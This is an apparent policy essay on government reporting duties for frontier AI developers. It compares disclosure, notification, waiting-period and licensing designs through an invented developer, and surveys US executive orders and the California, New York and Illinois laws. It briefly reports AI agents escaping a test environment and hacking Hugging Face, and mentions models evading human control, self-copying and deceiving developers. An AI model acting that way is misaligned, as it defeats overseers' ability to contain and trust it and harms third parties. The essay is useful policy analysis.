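# Government reporting of frontier AI development: a tool of transparency or a basis for intervention

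## What governments ask AI developers to report, and the two purposes it can serve

Government reporting of frontier AI development means that AI companies tell officials, or the public when a government requires it, what models they are training, what dangers they have found and what has gone wrong. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Researchers tend to define these models by what they might be able to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. That definition is hard to apply to a model that hasn't been built yet. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and legal duties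 start at 10^25 operations in the European Union and at 10^26 in most American texts.

These reports can serve transparency by informing customers, courts, investors and legislators about a model, so that they can respond as they see fit. They can also serve intervention, when an official concludes from a report that the model is too dangerous and orders the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer might write the same report in either case, because its purpose depends on what powers the law gives officials to act on it.

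### What the developer knows

A developer knows when its next training run will start and how large it will be. It knows where it keeps the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model) and who could copy them. It also knows the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack the model to draw out dangerous behavior, and how its own staff use the model in the months before anyone outside sees it. Officials know little of this unless somebody tells them. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) complained that governments had to rely on what AI companies volunteered, while a chemical supplier in the EU must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year.

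Companies volunteered little information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored the major developers on their own submissions. Their average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigations and 15% on the effects of their models once in use.

The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities can improve suddenly as models grow, that nobody can test for every task, and that users keep finding new abilities after release by retraining a model on special data or connecting it to tools. An honest report at release can therefore turn out wrong a few months later, so one report is rarely enough.

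Governments ask AI developers for several kinds of report. A safety framework describes in general terms how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds one. A model report gives the test results and safeguards for one model, usually at release. Developers file a notice of training or release to alert an authority to a coming model, and an incident report after a listed event, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model. A summary of risks from internal use covers models that the company runs but has not released, which could still be stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers model documentation, risk assessment and serious incidents, and California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incidents. The same report, from February 2026, found it too early to tell how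 either had affected actual risks.

### Four designs, and one invented developer

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans a training run of more than 10^26 operations for August and a release in December. In November, its testers find that in about one attempt in twenty, the finished model still helps a novice through several difficult steps of making a pathogen, even with all its safeguards on. Larkfield's managers believe better filters will fix this after launch, and they want to keep the December release date.

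Under **disclosure**, Larkfield must publish information or give it to the state, but the law gives officials no power over the model based on what the information shows. The company puts the one-in-twenty figure in its model report and releases the model on schedule. Officials can criticize the figure in public and warn hospitals, and customers can stop using the model. American state transparency laws such as SB 53 mostly work like this.

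**Notification** means a duty to tell an authority that a model exists, is in preparation or is about to be released. Larkfield would write to the authority in spring, before the August run. Officials would then have time to ask for the test results, line up experts and try to persuade the company, but they could not make it wait. McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry of this kind, in which developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. It would carry no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards. McKernon and colleagues still saw it as groundwork for later legal action, much as a company register gives a court the name of someone to serve with papers.

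If the law also imposes a **waiting period**, Larkfield may not release its model until a set time after filing its notice, and government testers can use that time to examine the model. With a 30-day waiting period and no approval requirement, Larkfield may release on day 31 whatever the testers found, unless some other law allows an order against it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US House on November 10, 2026, combines a waiting period with a good deal of approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. If it finished in time, release would generally depend on carrying out the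 NSA's recommendations.

**Approval**, or licensing, lets Larkfield proceed only once the authority has said yes. Officials could then hold up the release over the one-in-twenty figure for as long as they remain unconvinced, without a separate order. Anderljung and colleagues compared a license to deploy a model with the rule that a drug maker must properly test a drug before selling it. They also considered a license to train, because thieves can take a model before release and companies use their models internally well before then. One precedent they cited was the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the US need before anyone may test them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases approval on notification. Companies would give notice of training runs, describe their security, report large data centers and share safety tests, and only developers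 who submitted to this oversight would be authorized to train potentially risky models.

A quick way to compare the designs is to suppose that the authority never reads Larkfield's report. Larkfield then releases in December as planned under disclosure or notification, a little late under a waiting period, and not at all under approval. That last outcome is the main reason people who fear a catastrophe favor licensing, and the main reason people who fear a slow or understaffed agency object to it.

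### Two things called enforcement

People on all sides of this debate talk about "enforcing" AI reporting laws, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Enforcement of the reporting duty punishes a company for failing to report or for reporting falsely, whether or not its model is dangerous. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) contrasts fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of transparency duties in the EU AI Act with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, the likely sanction under AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. McKernon and colleagues proposed a fine set as a percentage of turnover, plus a rule that other businesses may use only registered models. That rule would keep an unregistered model off much of the market, but only until the developer registered it.

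An intervention is an order that changes what may be done with a model because of the risk it poses. Penalties for poor reporting, however large, do not let a regulator act on a danger that a developer has reported honestly. If Larkfield reports its pathogen result fully and on time, it has complied with the reporting law, and a regulator who can only punish bad reporting cannot act against it. That regulator could still fine a rival for filing three weeks late on a harmless model.

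Recent American proposals generally treat reporting and intervention separately, even when they contain both. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes a draft by the developer of the Claude models that includes safety plans, model reports and incident reports. Separately, the draft would let the Commerce Department halt a model, but only by going to a federal judge. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, that asks for both mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would link reporting to emergency orders.

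The two purposes support each other. Transparency helps a regulator choose where to look, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists better targeting of limited enforcement resources among the benefits of transparency for government. An official who wants to intervene needs facts, and the developer has most of them.

### The 2023 proposal

The separation goes back at least to Anderljung and colleagues. Their paper had two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They proposed three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility", and mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards.

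Without a standard, a government that receives reports has no legal basis for calling Larkfield's one-in-twenty figure too high. It also needs a compliance mechanism to act on a figure that exceeds the standard.

For visibility, the paper suggested voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. For compliance, its options ranged from voluntary certification to fines, exclusion from the market and licensing. It distinguished licensing from fines by timing, since a developer needs a license before starting an activity, while a fine follows a breach. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could start on visibility at once. They considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden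 developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried about rules that become fixed too early, regulators who know too little to resist the industry they oversee, and compliance costs that favor established firms.

They recognized that reporting carries its own risk, because a government file on frontier models and their owners is worth stealing. They advised collecting only what was plainly necessary and showing it to few people.

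### The order of 2023 and the rule that never took effect

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report red-team results and the safety measures they had taken. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's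 ability to copy itself.

Until the Secretary defined the thresholds further, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

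The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and in September proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. Larkfield's August run would have gone into the notice due on April 15. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order and on any other safety or national security concern. Larkfield would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to fix an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. After its activity stopped, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year.

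The proposed rule required notification, as defined above, and did not let the bureau delay or forbid a release, because the bureau relied on the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act exists to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In PocketLaw's copy, willful failure to comply is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. These penalties enforce the duty to report, but the section gives officials no power over the model itself.

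The bureau said it wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, which models were secure enough for defense products, and what adversaries might do with the technology. It also mentioned ensuring adequate safeguards against theft and misuse, but it did not propose any order that would let it impose them.

The regime also did little for openness. The Act bars publication of confidential submissions unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense. The public therefore could not see the reports or respond to them, and the officials who did see them gained no new power to act on a model. The reports could still help the government plan, and a later Congress could have attached powers to them.

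Critics thought even this went too far. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked statutory authority for parts of his order. If the authority for collecting reports was open to dispute, an order under the same section to stop a model would have been even harder to justify legally.

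President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. According to CIO Dive, he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and hostile to innovation. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, later pushed the White House to reconsider. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The new order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt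 to gain visibility without an approval process.

A developer can decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 9, 2026) named as a possible gap in coverage. The briefing also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration did this without a reporting law.

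## How disclosure works without a power to stop a model

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report, but don't let any official halt a model because of what a report contains. Supporters still expect the reports to change developers' behavior, through other people's reactions and the developers' own published promises.

### How a published report can change a decision

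Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose model helps a novice with a pathogen in one attempt in twenty, publishes a safety framework. In it, the company promises not to release any model that gives such help in more than one attempt in fifty. If the promise were voluntary, Larkfield could quietly drop it in November. A consumer-protection agency might sue over a false claim about the product, but would find it harder to sue over a change of plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so releasing the model unchanged in December would break the law, even though Larkfield, not the state, set the limit.

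Other people can act on the report too. A hospital chain can refuse to buy the model or ask for stronger filters in its contract. An insurer can raise the premium or exclude biological harm from the policy, and investors can ask what a lawsuit would cost. If someone is later hurt and sues, the report is evidence that Larkfield knew of the danger. Journalists can compare this year's figure with last year's, and staff who know the published account is wrong can tell the attorney general.

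Larkfield's managers can foresee all this, and they may fix the filters before release to avoid publishing a bad figure. That is probably the most useful effect, because SB 53 lets a developer publish its model report on the day of release, so customers and investors can react only once the model is out.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure rules work only when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the disclosing company notices and responds. Frontier AI makes these conditions hard to meet. A customer who buys a model to write software has little reason to switch just because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen, and most of the people the pathogen would kill aren't customers.

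### Evidence from pollution, water and restaurants

The most studied comparison is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The inventory itself sets no limit on releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade.

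Investors reacted when the first figures came out in 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, relative to what general market movements would have predicted. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industries did.

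It is much less clear how much of the overall decline the inventory caused. The inventory covered the whole country at once, so researchers have no similar group of factories it didn't cover and no comparable figures from before it began. Other pollution rules were also getting stricter. Linda Bui (2005) found signs that oil refineries' toxic releases fell partly as a by-product of older rules on other pollutants.

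The factories also reported their own figures, often based on estimates. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these figures with readings from government air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). For some chemicals, the monitors did not record drops as large as those the companies reported. The pattern of digits in the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid also suggested inaccurate reporting.

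*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, 2008), a better-designed study, followed 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. During that period, a federal rule began requiring suppliers to report their violations to customers, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every household. As a result, those larger suppliers cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. Few households can change their water supplier, so disclosure seems able to work through embarrassment and political pressure even when customers can't switch.

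But these suppliers were reporting violations of existing legal limits, so a household that read "two violations" knew its supplier had done something wrong. A reader of Larkfield's report has no limit to compare the one-in-twenty figure with, unless Larkfield has set one.

The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades is a reason for caution about disclosure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions just before the county introduced the grades. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

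In the second case, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and that the sickest patients had worse results. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

Disclosure can change what companies do, sometimes by a lot. The best evidence is the water study, which concerns a simple measure that is repeated every year and has a legal limit. Frontier model reports have none of these features yet. A company embarrassed by its factory's pollution can also reduce it the next year, whereas a developer can't recall model weights that a thief has already copied.

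### What three state laws let officials do

The three state laws are very similar and share many definitions word for word. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, although some of its duties start a year later.

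The table gives the consequences in three situations. For California, it uses the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a collection of AI laws. For New York, it uses the amended text from the New York State Senate. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose penalties match those Latham & Watkins gives for the signed law.

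| Situation | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's report is late, missing or false | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Same as New York, and also for skipping the annual audit |
| It breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
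| It reports truthfully and keeps to its framework, but the model is dangerous | No penalty and no power to restrict the model | No penalty and no power to restrict the model | No penalty and no power to restrict the model |

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a model report, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

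The penalties are also small for the companies they reach. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty, which could matter more than the cap. A developer also has a defense against a charge of making a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

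Larkfield's best protection is a vague framework. A release at one in twenty would clearly breach a promised limit of one in fifty, but if Larkfield had promised to apply "appropriate mitigations", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the filters were inappropriate by Larkfield's own standards. Larkfield could also weaken its framework, since all three laws let a developer change it if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and none requires the new version to be as strict as the old one.

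New York and Illinois each prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but neither law lets the state refuse the statement on safety grounds. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and contains nothing about the model's safety. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, but the Act describes these as additional reporting and publication requirements.

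Illinois goes further in checking compliance by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls this a move from transparency to verification.

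An auditor would help with the problem de Marchi and Hamilton found in the pollution data, where nobody had checked the companies' figures. But the Illinois auditor checks whether Larkfield kept its promise, and doesn't have to judge whether the promise was good enough. An unfavorable audit doesn't stop the model either, though it gives the attorney general evidence for a penalty case, and customers can read it.

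Suppose Larkfield has a weak framework, follows it, and truthfully reports a dangerous result. California officials can still forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and New York's office can pass its reports to other government bodies. The three laws also leave other legal duties in place, so an attorney general could seek a court order under consumer-protection or public-nuisance law. That would be a separate case with its own burden of proof, and the truthful report would be useful evidence.

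Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use don't reach the public, and they are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymized, combined information on incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Customers and investors therefore can't react to the individual reports, and the officials who see them can't restrict the model. The effect of these reports depends largely on whether an official passes them to somebody with more power.

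Employees may partly fill the gap. SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, even when the company has broken no rule. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, the only kind SB 53 provides for.

### The stronger bills that came first

California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which was also by State Senator Scott Wiener and reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required a developer to have the ability to fully shut down a model before starting to train it. The developer also had to write a safety protocol and give the attorney general access to an unredacted copy. Under SB 53, the developer can redact the public version to protect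 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years, but the Act does not require it to show that version to the state.

SB 1047 also barred a developer from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. Together, the ban and the injunction came closer to a power to stop a model than the shutdown requirement did. That requirement, which critics called a kill switch, got much of the attention, but it left the developer in control of the shutdown.

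Under SB 1047, Larkfield's one-in-twenty result could have become evidence that its December release was illegal, whatever its framework said. The state would still have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable, and people could disagree about what counts as unreasonable. SB 53 doesn't include that standard, so the dispute doesn't arise.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying also weakened the next bill, SB 53, before it passed.

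New York took a similar path, but after its legislature had passed a stronger bill. According to *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, that bill barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also required them to publish their test procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them, and let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as money.

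Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and an amendment then replaced the whole article before it could take effect. The new version omits the ban on deployment and the injunction. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million. It fairly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but the amendment removed the part of the Act that applied even to a developer who had reported honestly.

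*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no shutdown requirement in any of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The final texts of SB 53 and RAISE also dropped mandatory outside checks, which Illinois later adopted. The paper concludes that the heaviest approaches have failed to win support, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

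### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards in that case against the model acting on its own against its developer's wishes. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

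Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that the dispute could become the law's first test. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a case.

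The disclosure law partly worked here. An outside group could compare a published promise with a published account of a release, and the group made OpenAI answer in public. But OpenAI had written the promise itself, and the wording allowed both readings.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Wiener called a mistake. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer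 counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI anyway. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report, Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared its corporate restructuring. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether the industry complied with general state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. So in the most serious incident of SB 53's first year, the state turned to a negotiated agreement and to laws not specific to frontier models.

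Press coverage of these two episodes describes an accusation and an investigation, but no penalty under SB 53. The attorney general may have lacked the staff for a technical case early in the year. In February, Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

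The hack changed OpenAI's public position. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as having opposed the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems. It also wants stronger security throughout development. These rules would go beyond disclosure because they would govern how to run a test safely, but they still wouldn't let an official halt a model.

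### The case for transparency first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, took roughly this view in June 2025. It called for policy that would produce evidence as well as act on it. One of its examples was tobacco companies, which knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and hid this from the public for decades. Earlier disclosure would have given legislators and courts evidence to act on.

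Anthropic made a related proposal in July 2025, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It called for the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and for the law to forbid them to lie about their compliance. Anthropic argued that agreed standards could take months or years to develop, and that rigid government rules would be counterproductive because test methods go out of date within months. In September it endorsed SB 53, and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company praised the law for relying on disclosure rather than prescribed technical requirements.

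The argument for disclosure over fixed legal standards has considerable merit. A pathogen test written into law in 2024 might be useless for a model built in 2026, and a bad legal standard can be worse than none if companies do no more once they have met it. Disclosure also does little harm if the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. And as CSIS's comparison suggests, legislators have been able to pass disclosure requirements.

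Critics mostly accept disclosure but object to making it the only requirement. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the state laws necessary steps but points out that they don't guarantee an adequate framework. Developers can revise their own commitments at will. The group wants a federal regulator, rather than the developers, to write minimum standards that take account of what developers know. It also wants the government to have an emergency power for dangers that the standards miss.

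Vague wording and redactions make the problem worse. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording is stricter, but a company could satisfy it with a detailed account of a weak policy. Both states require only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. Larkfield could summarize its test as showing "limited assistance to novices in some cases" and redact the one-in-twenty figure on public safety grounds. The redaction might be justified, since a precise account of what the model does well could help someone misuse it.

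Supporters and critics disagree mostly about how long a government can safely wait. If severe harm is several years away, it makes sense to require disclosure now and set standards later. If a model can already cause such harm, the government will learn about it but have no way to respond. The Hugging Face hack somewhat favors the critics, because it showed that a model can break into another company during testing, before its developer has to publish a model report. But the incident became public anyway, and nobody died.

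The evidence from other fields also favors adding a standard fairly early. In the water study, disclosure worked alongside legal limits. A state could start with a modest standard, such as requiring each framework to contain a measurable threshold for every major risk. Larkfield would still choose its own thresholds, but it could no longer substitute a vague phrase like "appropriate mitigations".

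### The free-speech challenge

Congress could override these laws before anyone has properly tested them. Mondaq describes a House discussion draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Courts could also strike down parts of the laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 US Supreme Court decision, the government can fairly easily require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. If a law makes a company express an opinion, especially on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail that test.

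The court case *X Corp. v. Bonta* worries supporters of AI transparency. AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the state was making companies take positions on controversial categories of speech and could have informed consumers in a narrower way. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

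A few weeks before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. That requirement is closer to SB 53 because it demanded a risk assessment. But the risk came from the content of other people's speech, so the law looked like indirect censorship. A report on whether a model can help make a pathogen, or whether thieves could copy its weights, looks more like a safety report on a chemical plant.

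Later disputes have moved beyond social media. Business groups challenged two California climate laws, one requiring companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and the other their financial risks from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the risk law during the appeal but not the emissions law. The court gave no reasons, so little can be inferred from the order, but it is consistent with a distinction between reporting a measured quantity and reporting a judgment about risk. In December 2025 the AI developer xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, arguing that the law compels speech and forces the company to give away trade secrets.

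By the same reasoning, the parts of SB 53 safest from legal challenge are probably the factual ones, such as a model's release date or the fact that an incident happened. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to challenge because it requires judgment on a subject experts disagree about. California could reply that the law lets each company choose its own framework and only forbids misleading people about a commercial product. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the risk summaries and keep the incident reports. The public would then still get the release date and the list of supported languages, but not the test results that customers, insurers and courts would most need.

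## What must be reported, by whom and when

An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous will usually begin with a report that the developer wrote. A good decision depends on what triggered the report, what it had to include, who received it and when. The laws and bills differ a good deal on these points, and some of the facts an official would most want arrive late or not at all.

### What triggers a report

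Whether a developer has to report depends on how much computing power it used to train a model and how large the company is. Developers that have to report do so when they release a model, at regular intervals while they use one internally, and when something goes wrong.

Larkfield, the invented developer, would tell American officials little before its December release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count it as a frontier developer from the start of its August training run if it intends to use enough computing power, but neither requires it to report the run. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it, so Larkfield would probably have to write before training began. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves intention out of its definition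 of a frontier developer, so Larkfield could argue that it became one only when its run passed 10^26 operations.

If Larkfield is a large company, once it starts using the model internally it must send officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. In California it can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while under RAISE and the FRONTIER Act the receiving office has to agree. These summaries are mainly useful to officials, who can ask who has access to the model and how well the company guards it. Customers can't use them to avoid a model that isn't on sale yet.

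None of these three American texts requires Larkfield to report its one-in-twenty pathogen result as soon as its testers find it in November. The result isn't an incident, because the developer still controls the model and nobody has been hurt. It also isn't a risk from internal use, because the danger comes from people outside the company who will use the model after release. Larkfield first has to disclose the result in the model report it publishes with the release, so an official who might have wanted a delay may not learn of the result until that day.

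The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by requiring very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, which is a licensed private assessor. The assessor would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, so a result from November could still not reach the department until spring.

A framework proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials could use that information to judge how soon the next model might arrive.

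### A worked example of training compute

Engineers usually estimate the computing power used in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the model weights, and tokens are words or parts of words in the training data. The six counts the arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

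Suppose Larkfield's model has 10^12 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is 20% above the American threshold of 10^26 and twelve times the EU threshold of 10^25. If Larkfield stopped training at 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25. The model would probably be only slightly worse, but SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act would no longer apply to it. The EU's rules still would, because the total would be far above the EU threshold.

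The estimate also depends on the model's design, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Larkfield's model used a tenth of them, the total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

The American texts also count any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer applies to the model after the main run. If Larkfield stopped the main run at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and later added 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26, so the model could become a frontier model months after the main run had ended.

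### What a compute threshold misses

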